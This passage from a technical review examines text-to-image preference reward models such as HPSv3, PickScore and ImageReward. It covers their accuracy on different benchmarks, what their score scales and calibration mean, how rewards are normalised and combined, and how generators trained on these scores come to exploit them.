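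The training settings may also have put CLIP at a disadvantage. HPSv2 was trained with settings chosen for CLIP, while this ablation used those of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. A two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL also did poorly. It reached 66.3% on HPDv3, 10.6 points below the larger version, and scored below CLIP on the other three tests. Such a large gap between two sizes of the same network suggests that the smaller one may have needed different settings.

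### Older reward models on the HPDv3 test

Every older reward model that Ma and colleagues tested is much less accurate on HPDv3 than on HPDv2. HPSv2's accuracy falls from 83.3% to 65.3%, PickScore's from 79.8% to 65.6% and ImageReward's from 74.0% to 58.6%. The accuracy of MPS, which Zhang and colleagues trained on their MHP dataset, falls from 83.5% to 64.3%. HPSv3's accuracy falls by only 8.5 points, from 85.4% to 76.9%.

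Plain CLIP falls by 16.5 points, from 65.1% to 48.6%, which is about as far as the older preference models fall. CLIP has had no preference training, so narrow preference data cannot explain its drop. HPDv3 must be a harder test for some other reason, perhaps because its newer generators differ less obviously in quality.

The dataset ablation helps to explain why HPSv3 loses less accuracy between the two tests. When the same network was trained on a single older dataset, its accuracy fell by 15 to 17 points, much like PickScore's or ImageReward's. A large modern backbone therefore does not prevent the drop without suitable data. For the reasons above, it is still unclear whether that data has to be varied or only has to resemble the test.

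Some percentages in the paper's text exaggerate the differences. Ma and colleagues report that HPSv3 outperforms PickScore on HPDv3 by 17.2%, but this is a relative gain, and the gap is 11.3 percentage points. Their 19.3% figure for HPSv3's advantage over HPSv2 matches neither the 11.6-point gap nor the 17.8% relative gain.

### Ranking whole generators

A reward model that often picks the wrong image from a pair can still rank generators well, because averaging over many prompts cancels random errors. Suppose people prefer generator A's image to generator B's on 60% of prompts, and a reward model agrees with people on 65% of pairs and errs equally often whichever generator people prefer. It then scores A's image higher on 53% of prompts (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35). With 100 prompts, it would still rank B above A about a quarter of the time. With the 12,000 prompts in the HPDv3 benchmark, it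 would almost never do so. Averaging does not remove an error that always favours the same generator, such as scoring its colours too highly.

Ma and colleagues compared each reward model's ranking of generators with a human ranking, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. HPSv3 reached 0.94, HPSv2 0.87, PickScore 0.81, ImageReward 0.77 and plain CLIP 0.30.

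These figures come from very few generators. Another measure, Kendall's correlation, is the number of generator pairs ranked in the right order minus the number ranked in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. HPSv3's value is 0.8222, which is 37 divided by 45, and ten generators form 45 pairs. The benchmark lists eleven generators, so one was apparently left out of the ranking. If so, HPSv3 ranked 41 pairs correctly and four incorrectly.

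HPSv2's value of 0.76 is consistent with 38 pairs in the right order, four in the wrong order and three ties. Ma and colleagues report that HPSv2 gave Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev identical scores, which would produce the three ties. HPSv3's advantage over HPSv2 on this measure may therefore come entirely from distinguishing these three good generators. That is useful to someone choosing between them, but the data cannot establish that HPSv3 would rank new generators better. If the ten generators are treated as a sample, the rough 95% intervals for Spearman's correlation overlap, running from 0.76 to 0.99 for HPSv3 and from 0.53 to 0.97 for HPSv2.

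### How disagreement limits accuracy

No reward model can reach 100% accuracy if people disagree about the images. When 80% of people prefer the first image and the test label records one person's choice, the best possible prediction is wrong 20% of the time.

The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on how annotators' disagreement is spread across the image pairs. If the 65.3% agreement in ImageRewardDB comes from the same 78-to-22 split on every pair, a model that always predicts the majority's choice would score about 78%. If annotators were instead unanimous on 31% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, agreement would be the same, but the model would score only about 65% because it could do no better than guess on the divided pairs. Other patterns give limits between these two. HPSv3's 66.8% on the ImageReward test could therefore be close to the limit or about 11 points below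 it, assuming annotators disagree as much on the test pairs as on the rest of the dataset.

Pick-a-Pic may leave little room for improvement too. HPSv3's 72.8% is already above the 68.0% that outside judges reached, although ties may count differently in the two figures. HPDv3 has many annotators per pair and clearer majorities, so a better reward model can gain a larger lead. This could partly explain why the mixture's lead is so much larger on HPDv3.

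In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how labels affect measured accuracy. They had three experts relabel the pairs in GenAI-Bench, a 2024 benchmark with about 1,700 comparisons, and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. HPSv3's accuracy rose from 70.9% on the full benchmark to 81.0% on this subset, PickScore's from 70.0% to 79.2%, and HPSv2's from 68.8% to 78.1%. Some of the discarded labels were mistakes, but others probably belonged to pairs that are hard for anyone to judge, so the gains of nine or ten points reflect both cleaner labels and easier pairs.

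### Tests on newer generators

Ma and colleagues built HPSv3's training data and the HPDv3 test together, so tests from other teams are more informative. For *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 pairs of images from generators such as GPT-image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, most of which are newer than any in HPDv3. Nine general vision-language models first judged every candidate pair, and the team dropped the pairs on which almost all the models agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair. The team removed unclear cases and kept about half of the rated pairs. The annotators agreed 95.3% of the time on the pairs that were kept.

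The table compares accuracy on this benchmark and on GenAI-Bench with accuracy on HPDv3.

| Reward model | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, expert-verified pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 54.7 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 79.2 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 60.2 | 70.9 | 81.0 |

HPSv3 comes first on every test, but its lead over PickScore is 11.3 points on HPDv3 and only 0.9 to 1.8 points on the others. Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 pairs, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and HPSv3's 1.6-point lead there could be chance. Kan and colleagues ran the same benchmark and found a lead of 2.6 points. Either lead is small for a model with a much larger backbone than PickScore, more than twice as many training pairs and far more varied images. *HPSv3++* improves on HPSv3's GenAI-Bench result by 5.5 points,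 with a newer backbone as well as new data.

PickScore also, surprisingly, beats HPSv2, even though it was trained only on images from Stable Diffusion and close relatives, while HPSv2's training data covered more kinds of generator. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, found the same order when they compared reward models with human ratings of images from 14 open generators. The correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.498 for PickScore and 0.398 for both HPSv2 and ImageReward. Each pair had only one rater, which limits how high these correlations could be. Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training set, has more varied annotators and real user prompts, which may matter more than a few extra generators, but no experiment has isolated their effect.

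Hu and colleagues suggest that older reward models do badly because they learned from older generators. That is plausible, but the benchmark differs from the training data in other ways. Many of its prompts test reasoning or text rendering, while HPDv3's prompts come from Midjourney users and photo captions. The benchmark also leaves out pairs that nine AI judges found easy, which lowers the scores of automatic judges in general. Disagreement among people can explain little of the low accuracy, because the annotators agreed so often.

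Preference training still helps on the newer images. Plain CLIP scored 51.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, well below PickScore, and the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked to choose the better image, scored 50.4%. But newer general models do better than HPSv3 without special training on image preferences. Qwen3.5-9B scored 66.3% in Kan and colleagues' tests, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% in Hu and colleagues' tests. Kan and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 31,835 pairs, chosen to balance 42 kinds of prompt content, and reached 72.0%. Their model writes its own criteria and then compares two images directly, so the result does not isolate the value of balanced data. But it does show that a model with a strong backbone can reach high accuracy with far fewer than a million preference pairs.

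General models are also less accurate at comparing images from the same generator, the comparisons that matter most for GRPO. In Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro matched human preferences on 79.7% of cross-generator pairs but only 70.4% of same-generator pairs. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. Hu and colleagues did not publish this breakdown for HPSv3 or PickScore. If those models follow the same pattern, their overall accuracy overstates how well they rank a group of images from one generator.

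### Why accuracy does not guarantee safe optimisation

Accuracy is a good guide when a developer uses a judge only to choose among a few images. Hu and colleagues had seven general models pick the best of eight outputs, and the models with higher accuracy on the benchmark made better choices. Using GPT-5 as the judge raised the FLUX generator's score on a separate image test from 73% to 79%.

Using a reward model to train a generator is a harsher test than measuring its accuracy on image pairs. If a reward model greatly overrates one image in a thousand, perhaps because of an odd decorative sparkle, a test of 1,000 pairs would contain about two such images, which would change its accuracy by a fraction of a point at most. Ban and colleagues' training runs produce 1,152 images in each of 150 rounds. A generator would probably produce the sparkle in the first few rounds, and each time training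 reinforced it, the next round would contain more of it, until most of the images were ones the reward model overrates.

Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2-dev using only the score from a reward model trained on votes about images from more than 100 generators. The score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. Even the best version during training beat the original generator in only 50.7% of comparisons. With PickScore as the only reward, the figure was 46.1%.

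An accuracy test cannot detect some of a reward model's faults because the people who supplied the labels share them or rarely penalise them. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that people's overall ratings were closely related to an image's looks and style, but much less closely to whether it contained the requested objects. A reward model can therefore predict overall choices well while giving little weight to missing objects. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar problem with portraits. When photographs of faces were all scored with the prompt "a photo of a face", scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv3 and a later version of HPSv2 rose with the attractiveness of the face. If annotators also prefer attractive faces, this bias makes the reward model better at predicting their choices, and a generator trained on the score could raise it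 by making people better-looking than the prompt requires.

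## What the numbers on a score scale mean

Reward models are trained to match people's choices using only the difference in score between two images made for the same prompt. An image that scores 9 for one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an image that scores 7 for another. The size of the difference is supposed to correspond to the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring image, but nobody seems to have published a proper check of those probabilities for ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 or HPSv3.

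### A free constant for every prompt

Both images in a training pair share a prompt. Call the prompt c, and suppose someone adds a number b(c) to the score of every image for that prompt, using a different number for each prompt. For a pair in which people preferred image w to image l, the new gap is

(r_w + b(c)) − (r_l + b(c)) = r_w − r_l

The gap is unchanged, so the Bradley–Terry probability and the training loss are unchanged too. This is true of every pair in the dataset, so scores could rise by 5 for every armadillo prompt and fall by 20 for every kitchen-photograph prompt, and the network would fit its training data equally well.

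A score of zero has no fixed meaning, and a negative score does not show that an image is bad. Scores for different prompts are not strictly comparable either, so a developer who keeps every image scoring above 8 may keep mediocre images for some prompts and throw away good ones for others.

The constants are unlikely to vary wildly, because one network scores all the prompts and probably gives similar prompts similar constants. But the loss doesn't correct them. Training the model to also treat other examples in the same batch as bad matches could make scores more comparable across prompts. Kirstain and colleagues tried this with PickScore and found that it made the model less accurate.

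The constants do not affect comparisons between generators on the same prompts, because every generator's average contains the same constants and they cancel when one average is subtracted from another. They do affect comparisons between different sets of prompts. In the averages that Ma and colleagues publish, FLUX.1-dev scores 11.70 on prompts about characters and 9.39 on prompts about design, and ten of the eleven generators score higher on characters. Pairwise data is not enough to determine whether characters are easier to draw well or HPSv3 gives character prompts a higher constant.

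A shared constant cannot, however, change the order of two generators. Xu and colleagues found that Openjourney, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, had a slightly higher average ImageReward score than DALL-E 2 on real users' prompts (0.26 against 0.21) but a lower one on photo captions (−0.05 against 0.54). The generators' images must have changed relative to each other, whether because of the prompts or the smaller images used in the caption test.

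### From gaps to probabilities

Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, but the size of a point is fixed. Each extra point of gap between two images' scores multiplies the odds that the higher-scoring image is preferred by e, or about 2.72.

| Score gap | Chance that people prefer the higher-scoring image |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
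| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

This reading works only if the scores are on the scale used in training, and PickScore and HPSv2 scores often are not. Both models scale their text and image embeddings to length 1, so the inner product is a cosine, which lies between −1 and 1. The cosines of real images for the same prompt differ by a few hundredths at most. If they were used in the formula without rescaling, every prediction would be close to 50%.

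The models therefore multiply the cosine by a learned constant, usually close to 100 in CLIP models. This constant is called the temperature, although strictly the temperature is its inverse, about 0.01. A larger constant makes the prediction more confident for the same difference in cosine.

*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) shows two images for the prompt "an apple and a deer", one that annotators labeled a good match and one they labeled a bad match. PickScore's cosines were 0.227 for the good image and 0.208 for the bad one. Without PickScore's constant multiplier of 100, the gap of 0.019 gives the good image a 50.5% chance of winning. With it, the gap is 1.9 and the chance is 87%. ImageReward, which has no such constant, scored the good image 0.800 and the bad one 1.453, which gives the bad image a 66% chance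 of winning.

The code in the *Model Card for PickScore v1* multiplies the scores of several images by the learned constant, then applies a softmax to turn them into probabilities that add up to 1. For two images, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Each probability depends on the other images in the group, so 0.4 is a poor result in a group of two but a good one in a group of ten.

Wu and colleagues trained HPSv2 with a learned temperature, but the score they report is the cosine similarity times exactly 100. If training settled on a different multiplier, the gaps between reported scores are too large or too small by the ratio of 100 to that multiplier.

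### Typical ranges

| Reward model | Form of the score | Published values |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Output of a scoring head, with no limits | Generator averages from −1.24 to 0.54 in 2023 and about 1.4 in 2025; most single images between −2 and 2 |
| PickScore | Cosine, often times about 100 | 0.208 to 0.227 for four sample images, or roughly 21 to 23 after multiplication |
| HPSv2 | Cosine times 100 | Generator averages from 23.1 to 28.2 in 2023 and about 31 in 2025 |
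| HPSv3 | Output of a scoring head, with no limits | Generator averages from −0.24 to 10.55; up to 12.84 after selection by score |

The range for single ImageReward scores comes from *Ctrl-Z Sampling* (2025), and the 2025 averages come from *TTS-VAR* (2025), which writes an HPSv2 score of 31 as 0.31. The PickScore row is based on only four images from Kim and colleagues. The highest HPSv3 figure is for images that Ma and colleagues refined over several rounds, keeping the image with the highest HPSv3 score each time. This procedure favours images that HPSv3 scores too highly, so the rise from 11.34 in the first round can't be converted into a human-preference win rate.

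Papers sometimes describe these scales wrongly. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) states that ImageReward is normalised to run from 0 to 1, but the original ImageReward paper reports negative averages. The software toolkit DiffSynth-Studio includes all four reward models, and its documentation, *Image Quality Evaluation Metrics*, advises users to compare scores only within one metric.

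A narrow range of scores is a weakness only if the real differences between scores are small compared with the errors. The apple and the deer were only 0.019 apart on PickScore's cosine scale, but that prediction was confident and correct. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) plots HPS scores in a narrow band and ImageReward scores over a wider one, and warns that metrics with a restricted range have trouble separating good images from bad. Xu and colleagues likewise present ImageReward's wider spread as an advantage over CLIP, though a wide spread helps only if higher scores go to better images.

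### Reading HPSv3's averages as win rates

Ma and colleagues ran eleven generators on the same 12,000 prompts and averaged the HPSv3 scores. Kolors came first with 10.55, followed by FLUX.1-dev with 10.43. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) averaged 8.20 and Stable Diffusion 2 averaged −0.24. Putting the gaps into the Bradley–Terry formula gives these win rates:

| Comparison | Gap | Implied win rate for the first generator |
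|---|---|---|
| Kolors and FLUX.1-dev | 0.12 | 53% |
| Kolors and SDXL | 2.35 | 91% |
| SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2 | 8.44 | 99.98% |
| Kolors and Stable Diffusion 2 | 10.79 | 99.998% |

The table shows roughly which contests are close, but its figures are only rough, and the last two are not believable. They imply that Stable Diffusion 2 would beat SDXL about once in 4,600 comparisons and Kolors about once in 48,500. But if even 1% of human choices were random clicks, the weaker generator would win at least once in 200.

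The win rate calculated from the average gap is not the same as the average win rate across prompts. Suppose Kolors leads SDXL by 5 points on half the prompts and trails by 0.3 on the other half. The average gap is still 2.35, but Kolors would win 99% of the first half and 43% of the second, or 71% overall. The win rate levels off near 100%, so large leads on some prompts cannot make up for near-ties on others.

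Two generators can have similar average scores even when many individual pairs of their images are not close in quality. In HPSv2's data, Stable Diffusion 2.0 leads version 1.4 by an average of about 0.22 across four prompt styles, which implies a win rate of about 56%. If every pair of images were that close, two annotators would agree only 51% of the time, but they agreed on 65.2% of pairs from these two generators. Many pairs must therefore have had a clear winner, sometimes from one generator and sometimes from the other.

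Score gaps also need caution because training on majority labels can inflate them. When 9 to 19 people judge a pair in HPDv3, the training data record which image won, along with a confidence value used for filtering. If 90% of people would choose the first image in a pair, the majority of nine annotators would choose it 99.9% of the time. A network that learned perfectly from individual choices would give the two images a score gap of 2.2, whereas one that learned from majority labels would give them a gap of about 7. The larger gap correctly predicts the majority's choice but greatly overstates how often one person would agree. Less than half of HPSv3's training mixture has labels of this kind, so the effect on its scale is probably smaller than in this example.

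### What HPSv3's uncertainty does

HPSv3 gives two numbers for each image, a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. Ma and colleagues treat the score as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The predicted probability averages the Bradley–Terry formula over every combination of scores the two images might have:

P(1 preferred to 2) = ∫∫ sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) N(r₁; μ₁, σ₁) N(r₂; μ₂, σ₂) dr₁ dr₂

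The integral has no simple exact solution, but a standard approximation is close enough to show what happens:

P ≈ sigmoid((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(1 + π(σ₁² + σ₂²)/8))

The formula shrinks the gap between the mean scores to account for uncertainty, then converts it into a probability. With a gap of 2, the first image's chance of being preferred is 88% if both uncertainties are zero, 82% if both are 1, and 67% if both are 3. Averaging over the possible gaps pulls the prediction towards 50% because the curve flattens near 100%. If the gap is actually 5, the chance rises only from 88% to 99%, but if it is −1, the chance drops to 27%.

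Raising the uncertainty σ never moves the predicted probability past 50%. The image with the higher mean remains the favourite, so σ affects training but has no effect on pairwise accuracy afterwards. Suppose the network puts one image 2 points ahead of another, but the other is labelled as better. The loss is 2.13 without uncertainty and 1.11 if both uncertainties are 3. When the label matches the network's ranking, the same uncertainties raise the loss from 0.13 to 0.40. They therefore lower the average loss if the ranking contradicts the label on more than about a fifth of such pairs. This lets the network reduce the effect of careless or contested labels without shrinking the gap between the means.

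The same flexibility makes the mean scores harder to interpret. A gap of 2 between two images' means, with a σ of 3 for each, gives the same 67% probability of preference as a gap of 0.7 with no uncertainty, and we can't tell from a single choice which case applies. A high σ also doesn't necessarily show that people disagree about an image, since the network might also raise σ for images that are hard for it to score.

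Most users never see σ, the uncertainty in a score. The basic example in HPSv3's code documentation uses only the mean, and the published averages presumably do too. Neither the paper nor the documentation gives typical values of σ. If σ were 3 for both images in every comparison, Kolors's implied win rate against SDXL would fall from 91% to 70%, even before accounting for variation between prompts.

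### Three things people mean by calibration

Researchers use the word "calibration" for at least three different properties of a score.

- **Correct probabilities.** Among pairs where the reward model gives one image a 73% chance, people choose that image about 73% of the time.
- **Comparability across prompts.** A score of 9 means the same level of quality for a portrait as for a poster.
- **Correct order across generators.** Better generators get higher scores, from the weakest to the strongest, and no generator gets a bonus for its style.

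A reward model can have any of these properties without the others. Multiplying every score by ten would keep every ranking but raise a predicted probability of 73% to 99.995%. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would keep all the probabilities but make scores from different prompts incomparable. Adding half a point to the score of every FLUX.1-dev image would move FLUX.1-dev above Kolors without affecting any comparison between two FLUX.1-dev images.

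Which property matters depends on how the scores are used. Picking the best of several images for one prompt requires only the correct order within that prompt. A leaderboard needs the correct order across generators, and filtering a large image collection with a single cut-off requires scores that are comparable across prompts. Turning scores into win rates requires correct probabilities.

### Has anyone checked the probabilities?

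Researchers usually check calibration with a reliability curve. They sort held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and plot the share of correct predictions in each bin. A well-calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the curve's average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

Such checks exist for reward models in other fields. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes reliability curves for Bradley–Terry reward models in simulated control tasks, and the curves differ visibly between training methods. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors for models that judge text. The general model Qwen2.5-32B had an error of 26.7%, and two reward models trained with the paper's methods had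 errors of 10.6% and 5.2%. These two models were also more accurate, at 81.0% and 90.9%, compared with 69.6% for Qwen2.5-32B.

No one seems to have published an equivalent curve for ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 or HPSv3. The closest thing is a plot by Wu and colleagues, which compares pairs of generators in the HPDv2 test set. It shows the rate of annotator agreement for each pair against the difference between the two generators' average HPSv2 scores. Agreement tends to be higher where the difference is larger, as it should be.

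That plot supports the broad order of the scale but does not test the probabilities, because two annotators can agree with each other and both disagree with HPSv2. The plot also averages over all the prompts for two generators, which hides the clear wins that each version of Stable Diffusion must have had over the other.

To let PickScore predict ties, Kirstain and colleagues declared a tie whenever the two images' probabilities differed by less than a threshold, and chose the threshold that worked best on validation data. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, any split closer than 55 to 45 would be a tie. They chose a separate threshold for each of the other models they tested, which makes the accuracy comparison fair but also compensates for any miscalibration.

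Ma and colleagues compared each reward model's scores for image generators with the human results and report a normalised squared error of 0.029 for HPSv3, 0.038 for HPSv2 and 0.042 for PickScore. This error depends on the spacing between the generators' scores as well as their order. But normalising removes the scores' unit, so a low error cannot show that a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring image.

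The data for a real test already exist. HPDv2's test set has ten rankings of every group of images, so the model's prediction for each pair can be compared with the share of annotators who preferred each image. HPDv3's annotated pairs also have several judgements each, but a curve drawn only from the high-confidence pairs would show little about pairs on which annotators were almost evenly split.

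### How poor images and photographs shape the scale

HPSv2's average scores for twenty generators span about five points, while HPSv3's averages for eleven generators span almost eleven points, from Stable Diffusion 2 to Kolors. The units may differ somewhat, but training on wide-spectrum data should widen the range of scores. If people almost always prefer a modern image to a poor one, training keeps pushing the two scores apart, and a chain of such comparisons can make the full range much wider.

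The loss pushes two scores apart less strongly as the gap between them grows, from a strength of 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.0002 at the 8.44 points between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2. The loss would be almost the same if that gap were 6 or 11. Training on poor images therefore teaches the network to score them below good ones, but does not determine how far below. It also does nothing directly to separate the scores of two good images.

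Photographs extend the data at the other end and make a better zero point possible. Annotators still compare each photograph only with images generated from its own caption, so the free constant b(c) remains, but subtracting the photograph's score from the generated image's score cancels it. A difference of −1 then means that people would prefer the generated image to the photograph 27% of the time, if the probabilities are right.

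The HPDv3 benchmark includes the original photograph for some of its prompts, so a researcher could compare the scores of generated images with the photograph's score. The prompts from HPDv2 and from Midjourney users are text only, so they don't allow this comparison. A photograph's score is also not an upper limit, since people may prefer a striking generated picture.

Scores tend to bunch at the top of the scale. HPSv2, for example, gives Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev the same average score. All three are newer than any generator in its training data, so it can score them all as good, but it was never trained on comparisons between images of this newer kind and can't draw on them to separate the three.

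HPSv3 does give the three different scores, with 10.43 for FLUX.1-dev, 10.27 for Playground v2.5 and 10.26 for Infinity. Its top four generators are within 0.29 points of each other, which implies that the best would beat the fourth only 57% of the time. The four may be that close, or HPSv3 may understate the differences between them. The human ranking used to test HPSv3 shows only the generators' order, not how far apart they are, so it isn't enough to tell which is true.

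### Comparing an image with altered prompts

An early attempt to correct raw scores is TextNorm, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2024 to make scores follow the prompt more closely. It scores the same image against the real prompt and against several altered ones. For "a photo of two dogs", the altered prompts might be "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". With x₀ for the real prompt, x₁ to x_m for the altered ones and y for the image, the corrected score is

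e^(r(x₀, y)/τ) / (e^(r(x₀, y)/τ) + Σ e^(r(x_j, y)/τ))

where τ is a temperature and the sum runs over the altered prompts.

Suppose a picture of three dogs scores 1.2 for the prompt "two dogs" and a picture of two dogs scores 1.1, so the raw scores rank the wrong picture higher. For the altered prompt "three dogs", the first picture scores 1.9 and the second scores 0.3. If this is the only altered prompt and τ = 1, the corrected scores for "two dogs" are 0.33 and 0.69, which rank the picture of two dogs higher.

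To test TextNorm, Kim and colleagues had three annotators label each of 27,500 images as a good or bad match for its prompt. They measured how often a good match scored higher than a bad one for the same prompt, where 0.5 is chance. On prompts that specify a number of objects, TextNorm reached 0.807, compared with 0.731 for PickScore and 0.657 for ImageReward. Its lead was smaller on a mixed set of prompts, where it reached 0.788 and ImageReward, the better of the other two, reached 0.761.

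Much of the gain came from combining reward models. Averaged over all prompts, PickScore alone scored 0.764. Correcting the score with altered prompts written by a language model raised this to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822. Using random prompts instead gave 0.641, which is below the uncorrected score. When Kim and colleagues used the corrected scores to optimise images, people chose these images as the better fit to the prompt about twice as often as images optimised on the uncorrected scores.

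The method has a theoretical weakness because it compares scores for different prompts, and pairwise training does not determine how those scores compare. An arbitrary constant can be added to all of a prompt's scores without affecting the training. If the method uses only one altered prompt, these constants shift every image by the same amount inside the formula, so the order of the images stays the same. The order can change when there are several altered prompts, because the constants then affect how much each one counts. The test ranks images within one prompt at a time, so it does not show whether corrected scores are comparable between prompts.

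### Turning scores into win rates

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, replace each raw score with an expected win rate. They generate N images for a prompt with the original generator and calculate how often each image should beat the others:

R(i) = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ sigmoid(r_i − r_j), summed over all the other images j

This removes the constant for the prompt, because the formula uses only the gaps between scores, and it puts every reward model on a scale from 0 to 1. For the earlier group of armadillo images that scored 8, 9, 10 and 13, the win rates are 0.13, 0.34, 0.55 and 0.98. For the group that scored 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.5, they range only from 0.43 to 0.60. GRPO's advantage formula gave both groups identical values, whereas win rates keep the difference between a clear winner and a near-tie. Win rates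 also limit the effect of extreme scores. If the best image in the first group had scored 23 instead of 13, its win rate would have risen only from 0.98 to nearly 1.

Lee and colleagues train the generator on pairs of its own images, using the difference between the two images' win rates as the target. An existing method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the same kind of loss but sets the target to 1 for every pair, so comparing the two methods nearly isolates the benefit of knowing how large a preference is. With the reward model MPS as the only reward, images from the trained SDXL beat the original's 61.1% of the time with win-rate targets and 56.8% with IPO. MPS also judged these comparisons, so the figures show that win-rate targets raise the MPS score more effectively than IPO does, but not that people like the images better.

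A second reward can hint at the side effects of training. When the training reward was VILA, which scores how an image looks and ignores the prompt, the new images scored higher on a separate measure of fit to the prompt only 49.6% of the time with win-rate targets and 48.5% with IPO. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, did worse at 46.4%. Looks improved greatly with all three methods, as measured by VILA.

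Despite its name, this calibration uses no new human choices. It assumes the score gaps are correct, so an overconfident reward model will produce win rates that are too extreme. If someone uses PickScore's cosines without the scaling constant, the win rates will all be close to 0.5.

### Combining several rewards

Differences in scale cause the most trouble when developers add scores from different models. If HPSv3 scores vary by about 2 points from image to image and PickScore's cosine similarities vary by about 0.01, their sum ranks images almost exactly as HPSv3 alone does.

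*TTS-VAR*, which uses reward models to choose between partly finished images, handles the difference in scale between HPSv2 and ImageReward by applying a separate softmax to each model's scores and averaging the results. But the scale of the scores still affects the softmax. For two candidates, HPSv2 scores of 0.30 and 0.32 become 0.495 and 0.505, while ImageReward scores of 1.0 and 1.6 become 0.35 and 0.65. If the method used HPSv2 on the scale printed in the paper, ImageReward still almost entirely determined the combined score. With four candidates, the combination did slightly worse than ImageReward alone on both scores, 1.41 against 1.46 on ImageReward and 0.310 against 0.311 on HPSv2.

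In 2026 Ban and colleagues normalised each reward separately before adding them. Their rewards are a preference score, a measure of whether the image contains what the prompt requests, and a measure of whether it avoids unwanted additions. For each one they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation:

z = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The formula gives values centred on zero with no fixed limits, although the paper describes the result as a common scale from 0 to 1. The formula also gives all three rewards the same spread, and the paper then gives each a weight of 1.

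Rewards with equal spread can still differ in influence, because the free constants vary between prompts. The mean and standard deviation are calculated over a whole batch of 48 prompts with 24 images each, so they include differences between prompts as well as between images. Suppose a preference score has a standard deviation of 1 point among images for the same prompt, while its constants have a standard deviation of 3 points between prompts. The standard deviation of the batch is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, and dividing by it reduces the spread among images for one prompt to about 0.3. A reward with no such constants would keep a spread of 1. Training compares images for the same prompt, so that reward would have about three times as much influence, despite the equal weights.

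The constants can also interfere with a safeguard. When a detector finds a known exploit in an image, Ban and colleagues cancel the image's preference reward, but only if the reward is above zero, meaning above the batch average. If a prompt has a low constant, even its best-scoring image may fall below that average, so an image with the exploit keeps its advantage over the prompt's other images. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The effect of the normalisation is also unknown, because the paper's ablation varies several other parts of the recipe but always includes the normalisation.

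## How generators exploit preference scores in training

When a generator is trained on a preference score, the score often keeps rising after the images stop improving. The faults that appear in the images depend partly on the reward model, so its training data may be responsible. But the training method and the backbone also matter, and few experiments separate the effects of all three.

### One generator and four rewards

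Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro four times on the same prompts, with a different reward each time. One reward was HPS, for which they cite the HPSv2 paper. Another came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture. A third was ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the fourth combined HPS with the detector. They also tracked several other scores during each run of about 3,000 steps.

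Each reward mainly raised its own score and closely related ones. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but the images matched their prompts less well. Training on the detector or ORM had the opposite effect. PickScore, which was used only for evaluation, did not rise consistently in any run. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains. When HPS was the only reward, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

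The images changed in line with these scores. HPS produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, and adding the detector did not fix this. The detector and ORM produced plain scenes built around a single object. Broken shapes appeared in all four runs, including the misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. An object detector could plausibly find both a person and a bear in that last image and give it the maximum score.

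### A test on broken shapes

Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images to test whether reward models detect such flaws. Each pair had one intact and one flawed image for the same prompt. A reward model was correct if it scored the intact image higher, and a tie counted as half correct.

| Reward model | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
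| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so HPS did no better than guessing. UnifiedReward, a multimodal model fine-tuned to score images, gave tied scores on almost half of the pairs and was right on 78% of the rest. GRPO gives equal advantages to images with equal scores, so a tie doesn't discourage the flawed image.

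ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own addition. It puts a yes-or-no question about flaws to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, and uses the probability of each answer:

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

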